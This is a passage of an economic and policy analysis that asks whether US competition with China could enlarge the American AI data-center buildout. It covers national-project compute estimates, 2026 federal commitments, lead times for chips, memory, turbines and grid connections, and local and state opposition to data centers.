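| The same, plus 17 million chips that companies would not have bought | 44 million | 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP | about 24 times |

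Only the last row enlarges the buildout, and it has a fairly small effect on the training run. Seventeen million extra chips would make the run about 1.6 times as large, an increase that normal growth would produce in about four months.

Using every chip for one run would also be extremely disruptive. For 100 days, OpenAI and Anthropic could not serve customers, and researchers throughout the country could not run other experiments. At Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 billion a year to own and run a gigawatt, this would cost about $50 billion, not counting compensation for broken contracts. Customers have signed orders worth about $1.8 trillion with Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet alone. A government might accept this disruption in a war. Otherwise, it seems more realistic to expect the four- to fivefold gain from pooling the chips but giving one run only its usual share.

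Even that would give the United States a better chance of having the most capable AI, which is what Aschenbrenner wants from a state project. But merging the companies would end the competition among them, so the project could produce a larger training run in its first year and a smaller buildout a few years later, unless public money made up the difference.

### The estimate at 2026 spending

When Berg and Ho wrote, they expected American companies to spend roughly $244 billion a year. The four largest spenders now expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. That is 2.4 percent of US GDP, three times NASA's peak share, using the GDP of about $30.5 trillion implied by Berg and Ho's percentages. The AI portion, estimated earlier at about $475 billion worldwide, equals 1.6 percent of US GDP.

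Hardware has also become cheaper than Berg and Ho expected. Their assumptions imply a total cost of about $43,000 per H100-equivalent in the second year of purchases, but the Abilene expansion cost about $31,000 per H100-equivalent. At Abilene's prices, an Apollo-size budget would buy about 8 million H100-equivalents, rather than the 5.6 million they calculated. But the four companies' AI spending in 2026 alone would buy about 15.5 million at the same prices.

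The pooling estimate of 27 million chips looks slightly low. If the four companies kept AI spending at its 2026 level in 2027 and compute became 30 percent cheaper, they could buy about 36 million H100-equivalents over the two years. If three-quarters of those went to American sites, the total there would be about 27 million, not counting older chips or those of Oracle and SpaceXAI. The gain from pooling has probably grown in absolute terms since Berg and Ho wrote, while the gain from an Apollo-size budget has become less important.

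How much compute a project would add now depends on how much company spending its purchases would replace. The table compares several budgets with the $475 billion.

| Annual project budget | Share of GDP | H100-equivalents at Abilene's prices | Increase in AI spending if none of it replaces company spending | Increase if half does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $122 billion (Manhattan Project's peak share) | 0.4% | 4 million | 26% | 13% |
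| $244 billion (NASA's peak share) | 0.8% | 8 million | 51% | 26% |
| $475 billion | 1.6% | 15.5 million | 100% | 50% |
| $950 billion | 3.1% | 31 million | 200% | 100% |

Doubling AI investment would thus take $475 billion to $950 billion a year, or two to four times NASA's peak share of GDP. If company spending grows by another three-quarters in 2027, the range rises to roughly $830 billion to $1.7 trillion. The trillions that Aschenbrenner predicts Congress will appropriate are therefore about what a project would need to change the scale of the buildout. An Apollo-scale project would be too small. Even if all of its spending were additional, it would raise investment by 51 percent, which the companies would add themselves in about nine months at their recent growth rate.

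More spending does not always get the country more chips. Suppose manufacturers could supply only 15.5 million H100-equivalents in a year and companies did not cut their budgets. If the government then spent $244 billion on chips, the average price would rise by about half. The project would get about 5.3 million H100-equivalents, but companies would otherwise have bought all of them, so the country's total compute would not increase. Higher prices might lead manufacturers to expand production, but not in time for that year's purchases.

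If investors forced the four companies to halve their AI budgets, an Apollo-size project would be just about large enough to replace the lost spending. If Congress approved the money because of rivalry with China, that rivalry would then explain half of the buildout.

### Why a national project may not happen

Berg and Ho list several problems with their estimate. The government might start the project only because of a war over Taiwan, and the same war could cut off the supply of Nvidia chips, although it could also make officials more determined. Buying so many chips could raise their price. Developers also have to test their methods at intermediate sizes before attempting a training run hundreds of times larger than any before it, and extra chips can't eliminate the time those tests take. Berg and Ho suggest this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and required more work than expected.

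A project started in response to a crisis would also have a timing problem. If an alarming AI demonstration in 2027 convinced Congress to act, the government could try to pool existing chips fairly soon, but most new sites would take about two years to build and would open in 2029 or later. A government that believed it had only months would find pooling chips more useful than building sites, so a very urgent race could lead to a national project that barely enlarged the buildout.

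Differences in private funding also weaken the historical comparison. In 1941 private companies had no customers for an atomic bomb, so the factories would not have been built without government money. AI companies have customers and investors who pay for most of their data centers. The government can buy access to the results, restrict exports and impose security requirements without owning the chips. During the Second World War it paid Boeing to develop the B-29 bomber, which Situational Awareness describes as more expensive than the Manhattan Project. The Defense Department also funded the computer network that became the internet without a program like the Manhattan Project.

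Supporters can reply that the Manhattan Project started slowly too. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs in 1939, but the committee Roosevelt set up gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 at first, about $135,000 today. The government didn't begin a full-scale effort until December 1941. So the modest federal programs of 2026 could still lead to a state project, although most small government programs never become large.

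Even officials who agreed with Aschenbrenner about superintelligence might prefer to leave the chips spread among companies, because a single large project would be an easier target for sabotage.

### What Washington has committed

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made the clearest official call for a national project. The first of its 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, was that Congress "establish and fund" a program like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI, which the Commission defined as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. The Decoder reports that the Commission wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-center companies and give the work the Pentagon's highest priority rating. But the Commission proposed no specific investments, according to Tong's *US government commission pushes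 Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*.

Since then, the Commission seems to have shifted its attention to other issues. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opens with a proposal to combine several offices that enforce export controls and sanctions. Radio Free Asia's Chinese-language summary of the 2026 report describes recommendations for security reviews of Chinese open models and for limits on chip exports, but none for an AGI program. The summary doesn't cover all 30 recommendations, so the Commission may not have dropped the idea.

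One of the 2026 proposals would require companies that export advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales don't displace American needs. It covers advanced chip production, high-bandwidth memory and the packaging that joins them. If Congress adopted it, American data centers could get more chips without public spending on compute.

About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's AI program for science, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Companies have committed another $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and other support. Most of the company support comes from 11 companies, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI, according to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for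 Genesis Mission*.

These commitments are very small compared with the buildout. The agencies' $5 billion is about two days of spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Much of the public money pays for research, and many of the companies' contributions probably use chips they already own. Even if the Energy Department could spend the entire $7.5 billion on data centers, it could afford only about as much compute as the Abilene expansion, or roughly 245,000 H100-equivalents. The companies are also lending compute to the government, whereas in a national project of the kind Aschenbrenner describes, the government would pay for the companies' compute.

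The research is also mostly unrelated to AGI. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in the first year. Twelve of the larger ones received a total of $159 million in October, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*. They include a simulation of a fusion device, methods for extracting rare-earth elements and an assistant for operating particle accelerators.

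Congress has been reluctant to pay for more. Both chambers rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft in November 2026 would allow up to about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. The five companies spend that much in about four and a half hours. Darío Gil, who directs the program, told FedScoop that it is "limited by funding" and will take a decade. He also rejects reports that his office is taking money from other research to pay for Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

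The administration's two initiatives in autumn 2026 were about oversight and coordination. On September 29, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as a voluntary agreement for the companies to police themselves, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of those measures provides public money or compute.

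Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is a task force that coordinates federal agencies and their dealings with companies and the public. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that it will not operate as an AI research laboratory. The announcement quoted in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* doesn't mention a budget or any chips.

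| Federal action | Public money | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's recommendation, November 2024 | no amount proposed | none |
| Genesis Mission, since November 2025 | over $5 billion committed by agencies | part of the companies' $2.5 billion in contributions |
| White House accord, September 2026 | none in the reported terms | none in the reported terms |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | none announced | none announced |

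The force could still matter later. It answers directly to Trump and his chief of staff, and it has 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to report on AI's risks and the government's proper role, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high." If his report recommended public funding for compute, it would be the first sign that the administration is considering a national project of the size Berg and Ho analyze.

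Congress would have to provide the money, and Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to investigate AI companies and a bipartisan push for stricter chip controls. The push gained strength when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump intervened.

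Licensing records released during the scandal suggest that the administration has hardly treated chips as a strategic reserve. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. But if most of the chips were H200s, which do arithmetic about as fast as H100s, the department had approved over three times as much compute for China as the Genesis Mission could buy with its commitments.

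## Which limits on the buildout rivalry can loosen

Competition with China can speed up the buildout only where a government controls the cause of the delay. Even with unlimited money, a president would have to wait for chip factories, gas turbines and grid connections, and would usually need the consent of states and towns.

### Why larger steps take longer

In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the wait for it. Renting a few thousand chips takes almost no time, and buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A data center for hundreds of thousands of chips usually takes one to two years. A site of over 1 GW takes one to three years, since builders can open it in phases, but Meta expects its Hyperion site to take four to five. When orders exceed what chip factories can make, developers also have to wait about two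 years for an upgraded factory or four to five for a new one.

Longer waits can also slow growth by delaying decisions about further investment. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, so Epoch AI expects them to fund a smaller step and see what it earns before deciding on the next.

A simplified version of the calculation starts with OpenAI's compute in mid-2025, worth about $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. The first 2.2-fold increase takes a year, and each later one takes about four months longer than the one before. This is because a tenfold increase adds about a year, and 2.2-fold is about a third of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale.

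| Value of the company's compute | At constant growth | With lengthening waits |
|---|---|---|
| $33 billion | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| $73 billion | mid-2027 | late 2027 |
| $160 billion | mid-2028 | mid-2029 |
| $351 billion | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| $773 billion | mid-2030 | late 2033 |
| $1 trillion | late 2030 | late 2034 |

This is close to Epoch AI's own result, in which a trillion-dollar cluster arrives in about 2035 instead of about 2030. Epoch AI also considers it plausible that a tenfold increase adds only four months, which would put the date in early 2032.

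The slowdown depends on companies waiting for one site to earn returns before they order the next. If they don't wait, each site still takes longer to arrive, but growth can continue at the same rate. In 2026 they don't seem to be waiting, and the record for compute at a single site is still doubling every seven months. A government worried about China could encourage them to continue by guaranteeing to buy the compute, so that they could commit before knowing the returns.

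Urgency can also shorten construction. xAI completed the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, while such projects typically take one to two years. xAI was competing mainly with other American developers, and it could buy chips that Nvidia's suppliers already had the capacity to make.

### Chips and memory

Upgrading a chip factory means waiting 12 to 18 months for equipment, largely from the Dutch company ASML, then installing it and getting it working reliably. Epoch AI estimates that a new factory takes four to five years. Construction alone takes around three years at TSMC's Arizona site, which leaves one to two years for permitting and other preparation. Faster approvals could save roughly that much at most.

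Aschenbrenner's 2030 forecast requires four times TSMC's 2024 capacity for advanced chips. With lead times of four to five years, work on the new factories would have to start in 2025 or 2026. A government that became alarmed in 2028 could subsidize more factories, but they would open in 2032 or 2033.

Packaging plants, which join processors to high-bandwidth memory, appear to be faster to build than new chip factories. The Korean manufacturer SK Hynix planned to build a $13 billion plant for packaging and testing this memory between April 2026 and the end of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030*. But such a plant is useful only if there are enough memory chips to package.

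Memory is already scarce. Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Hynix's parent group, said in March 2026 that the supply of silicon wafers for memory was more than 20 percent below demand and that expanding it would take at least four to five years. In August, SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, predicted that the shortage would last until the end of 2030, according to Eastmoney's *SK海力士CEO预计存储芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (2026).

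Both men benefit when customers believe this, because fear of a shortage keeps prices high and leads buyers to sign long contracts. SK Hynix had record revenue of $78.3 billion in the third quarter, as Ganglani reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (2026). But SK Hynix's contracts support the prediction. The company has long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). New plants from Samsung and the American company Micron are not expected to begin production until 2028.

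SK Hynix has about 57 percent of the market for high-bandwidth memory, so Washington has to influence a foreign company. According to TweakTown's *Sound the alarm, DRAM shortage and memory crisis could last until 2030*, Chey says that a plant takes equally long to build in any country, but that the company can respond faster in Korea because it already has infrastructure there. SK Hynix broke ground on a plant in Indiana in August 2026. Kwak expects the plant to make the state a key American base for high-bandwidth memory by 2030, which is too late to relieve a shortage in 2028.

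Memory makers can supply AI companies sooner by making less memory for other products. They have already shifted production toward AI chips, and in February the research firm Gartner predicted that higher memory prices would help reduce PC shipments by 10.4 percent and smartphone shipments by 8.4 percent in 2026. A government could increase this shift by giving data centers priority. The buildout would grow somewhat and fewer phones and computers would be made, but total memory production would not rise until new plants opened.

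### Turbines and the grid

Many developers generate power on site because grid connections take so long. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that acquiring on-site power takes one to two years and can bring a data center into operation at least a year sooner. Most of these developers use gas turbines or engines. Large turbines now take two to three years or more to arrive, and GE Vernova, one of the main manufacturers, is sold out through 2028. Smaller turbines are available sooner.

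Companies already have a strong commercial reason to pay for speed. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' financial model, a year's delay reduces a site's value more than three times as much as doubling the cost of its turbines. If high prices have not led turbine manufacturers to expand faster, political appeals about competition with China probably won't either. A government could order manufacturers to serve data centers first, but a utility or a foreign customer would then get its turbines later.

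Competition with China may even make some equipment scarcer. Large transformers, which convert electricity between high and low voltage, now take more than two years to arrive on average and up to five, compared with about one year before Covid. Many critical parts come from China, and uncertainty over tariffs has lengthened the wait.

For new power plants, getting permission to join the grid can take longer than construction. Connecting a new source of power in the United States took an average of five years in 2023, up from less than two in the early 2000s. Companies have found ways around this, such as restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island. Mondaq's *“Large Loads”—Meaning Data Centers—Won’t Wait* summarizes a paper by the economists Jeff Makholm and Laura Olive, who consider electricity a tighter constraint on data centers than land or water.

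Microsoft's third-quarter capital spending was almost $5 billion below plan because companies that rent out AI chips delivered capacity late, according to 聯合新聞網. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expects some of that capacity to arrive in the first half of 2027. More public money would not have helped, since Microsoft had already budgeted for the capacity.

The federal government has more influence over the rules for grid connections, although it shares control with states and regional grid operators. On June 18, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered six regional operators to justify or change their rules for large electricity users. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that the orders did less than the Trump administration wanted. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions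 if the operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). But FERC left siting decisions to the states (Holland & Knight, 2026, *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders*).

PJM, the grid operator for much of the Midwest and East Coast, has proposed studying data centers together with the power plants that would supply them. The study would take 12 months, and PJM says the process should be twice as fast as the current one, which would save about a year. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* reports that PJM expects to accept the first applications in late November 2027. The first studies would finish around the end of 2028, and developers might still have to wait for new lines and transformers.

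PJM expects data centers to add 30 GW to peak demand between 2024 and 2030, or about 5 GW a year. If every project came online a year earlier, the region would have roughly 5 GW more data center load at any given date, provided that enough chips were available. This gain would be large, but it would come after 2028, and only part of it could be due to rivalry, since FERC said it acted because existing rules didn't suit the size and speed of new demand.

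A faster study does not guarantee enough electricity either. PJM expects a power crunch to begin in 2027. In an emergency, it wanted to reduce supply first to large new users that had not brought enough new generation. FERC rejected most of that plan in October, partly because it intruded on the states' authority (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

### Federal permits and land

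The Trump administration has argued for faster approvals partly by citing competition with China. In July 2025 it published an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race* and the White House order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. Trump and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum have also promoted data centers on federal land, partly to get around state and local opposition, according to *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion*, an article in the partisan outlet American Journal News.

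These are the limits a president can loosen most directly, because federal agencies report to him. But an order to federal agencies doesn't replace a town's zoning approval or a state's environmental permit. Building on federal land could avoid some of those approvals, though a remote site still needs power, and Congress can restrict how the land is used. At least a dozen Democrats have proposed or endorsed bans on data centers on public land, and one of the senators working on legislation will lead the Senate energy committee in 2027.

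The Senate passed a broader permitting bill 62 to 33 on November 19, 2026, just over two weeks after the midterms. It would speed up reviews of power plants and transmission lines and limit lawsuits against them, according to KSL's *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews*. The bill went to the House, which had passed a more limited version the year before.

The bill's supporters emphasized American electricity prices, which had risen 39 percent in five years. The bill would also make data centers pay for the power they use. Senate majority leader John Thune said it would save the average household hundreds of dollars a year, according to WXXI News' *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill amid environmental concerns* (2026). Trump called it a win for American energy "independence and dominance". If the bill becomes law, it could do more for the buildout than many measures aimed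 at China, but much of its support came from concerns that would exist without China.

### Whether voters accept the China argument

Appeals to national rivalry should affect local consent more than any other limit on the buildout. They might persuade a town to accept a data center, but they cannot speed up turbine deliveries.

Politicians from both parties have tried to counter opposition to data centers by citing competition with China. In December 2025, when asked about the unpopularity of data centers, Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, asked whether AI would be developed in the United States or "communist China", according to Semafor's *China’s AI threat becomes bipartisan issue* (2025). In an essay for the Atlantic Council, energy consultant Jeannie Salo argues more fully that the United States could lose the AI race even with the best engineers if local opposition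 prevents it from building enough infrastructure. She imagines American forces in 2030 waiting for computing capacity that permitting disputes have delayed.

Before the midterms, Trump went further and said China "could not be happier" with the movement against data centers, according to a Wall Street Journal column republished by the Hindustan Times. He may well be right, since a slower American buildout would help China catch up. Other supporters of the industry suggested, on little evidence, that Chinese propaganda was behind the opposition. In June, OpenAI banned two groups of accounts, probably from China, that had used ChatGPT to write posts blaming data centers for higher electricity prices. A member of its investigations team said some suspected posts had about three views, and that the company was not attributing the whole debate to foreigners.

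In July 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the country's first statewide moratorium on permits for new large data centers, which gives regulators up to a year to write stronger environmental and consumer protections. Trump demanded that she reverse it immediately, and she refused within hours (Stan, *Trump calls New York’s data centre pause a ‘terrible decision’*, 2026).

Texas is a more revealing case, because its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had promoted the state as "the epicenter of AI development". On August 3 he ordered an audit of data centers waiting to connect to the grid. In response, ERCOT, which runs the main Texas grid, paused its study of the first group of large users and its approvals for data centers of 75 MW or more to switch on. In September Abbott also told the state environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers.

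The agency resumed issuing permits in mid-November, and some news stories reported that Texas had lifted its freeze. But as of November 28, National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* had found no public sign that the pause on grid approvals had ended. ERCOT's reports were due on December 10, and the state utility commission planned to discuss them a week later.

The grid pause affects a very large number of proposed sites, many of which will never exist.

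| Requests to connect to the Texas grid, September 2026 | Projects | Power |
|---|---|---|
| First tier of ERCOT's study | 204 | 66.4 GW |
| Second tier | 158 | 127.9 GW |
| Excluded from the study | 373 | 302.2 GW |

Texas's record peak demand is a little over 90 GW. Even the first tier exceeds the 56 GW of data centers operating in the United States. About 90 percent of the requests are for data centers, and ERCOT has been asking developers to prove they have land and permits. This could help serious projects by removing speculative ones from the queue. But Ed Hirs, an energy specialist at the University of Houston, thinks the audit's questions about finances and ownership could drive some developers away, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026).

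Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a three-month delay costs a 100 MW site about $178 million. If losses grow in proportion to site size, a 1 GW site would lose about $1.8 billion.

Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who attacked him for welcoming data centers. She says she would block permits for projects that are a bad deal for Texans or that residents had no say in. KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* reports that Morgan Stanley called her victory the most important result for data-center development. The bank expects new state rules to divide the country into places that accept data centers and places that don't.

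The local votes were more direct. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that 46 of the 47 ballot measures counted by November 4 favored tighter controls. The following week, Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its moratorium to the end of June 2027. Memphis, home of Colossus 2, already had a temporary pause and was working on permanent rules.

Polls found similar opposition. About three-quarters of voters in the AP Voter Poll opposed a new data center in their community. In an ABC News poll, 72 percent opposed one in their community, and 66 percent opposed building more anywhere in the country. The small difference weakens the China argument, because if most opponents accepted that the country needed data centers and only wanted them elsewhere, far fewer would oppose building them nationally.

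These results don't measure the argument's effect precisely. Ballot measures are most likely where residents are already angry, and opposition might have been even stronger if nobody had mentioned China. Only about a quarter of voters called data centers crucial to their vote for Congress. But after months of warnings about China, officials still face heavy pressure to restrict construction. *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that 94 percent of the governors elected support regulation or restrictions, and 35 percent support bans or moratoria.

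The effect on the total buildout is harder to estimate. Salo cites a count of 75 projects, worth more than $130 billion, that companies delayed or canceled amid local opposition in the first quarter of 2026. At Abilene's full cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, these projects would total about 3.4 GW. If the project values exclude chips, the total could be around 11 GW. Some of these projects will go ahead later or elsewhere, so the permanent loss is probably smaller.

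Paying communities may work better than warning them about China. A year's delay costs a 100 MW site about $550 million, so its developer could offer a town of 50,000 nearly $11,000 per resident to avoid that delay and still save money. Payments would not address every objection, particularly in places short of water.

Trump moved toward this approach after the midterms. On November 20 he told communities to take the companies' money instead of blocking them. He also said he would not allow American companies to build data centers abroad because "China will take all of them", according to The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas*. He threatened a "tremendous tax" on companies that tried, though only Congress can impose one. The White House didn't explain how the ban would work.

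If the government enforced such a ban while American towns kept refusing new sites, competition with China would make the buildout smaller, because companies could no longer move rejected projects to Canada or Finland. Washington could try to override local bans. Overcash (2026) argues in *How Trump can fight data center bans* that Trump already has the legal tools to override state moratoria. Using them would probably lead to lawsuits, which could delay a company for as long as a one-year moratorium would.

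### Lead times and the date of automated research

OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. The table shows the latest date each step could start for its result to be in use by then. The lead times come from Epoch AI, Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and SK Group.

| Step | Usual wait | Latest start | What a government worried about China could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy chips from existing factories | about 6 months | September 2027 | give American buyers priority |
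| Build a data center for hundreds of thousands of chips | 1–2 years | March 2026 to March 2027 | speed up federal permits |
| Build a site of over 1 GW | 1–3 years | March 2025 to March 2027 | offer federal land |
| Acquire on-site power | 1–2 years | March 2026 to March 2027 | give data centers priority for equipment |
| Get a large gas turbine | 2–3 years or more | March 2026 or earlier | reassign existing orders |
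| Get a large transformer | 2–5 years | March 2023 to March 2026 | reassign existing orders |
| Upgrade a chip factory | about 2 years | March 2026 | subsidize the upgrade |
| Build a new chip factory or expand memory wafer supply | 4–5 years | March 2023 to March 2024 | subsidize the plant and speed up permits |
| Connect a new power plant to the grid | about 5 years | March 2023 | speed up studies |

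By December 2026, most of these dates have passed. If OpenAI meets its target, companies have probably already ordered most of the hardware that will matter at that point, or reserved the factory capacity to make it. A political response in 2027 could speed up data centers already under construction and decide who gets scarce chips and turbines, but would do much less to increase the total. This is an inference from typical lead times, but exceptional projects like Colossus show some steps can go much faster.

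The inference also applies only to the first automated researchers. Chips that arrive in 2031 could still be very valuable, because companies would need them to run many more of these researchers and to serve customers, and superintelligence might require much larger clusters. AI might also shorten the waits by improving designs or running construction robots, although Epoch AI considers this speculative.

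A government that expects to need much more compute in 2031 would have to support new chip and memory factories in 2026 or 2027. That is before OpenAI's target date for automated research, so the government would have to act without knowing whether the target would be met. Many of its voters would also be trying to stop the data centers that would use those chips.
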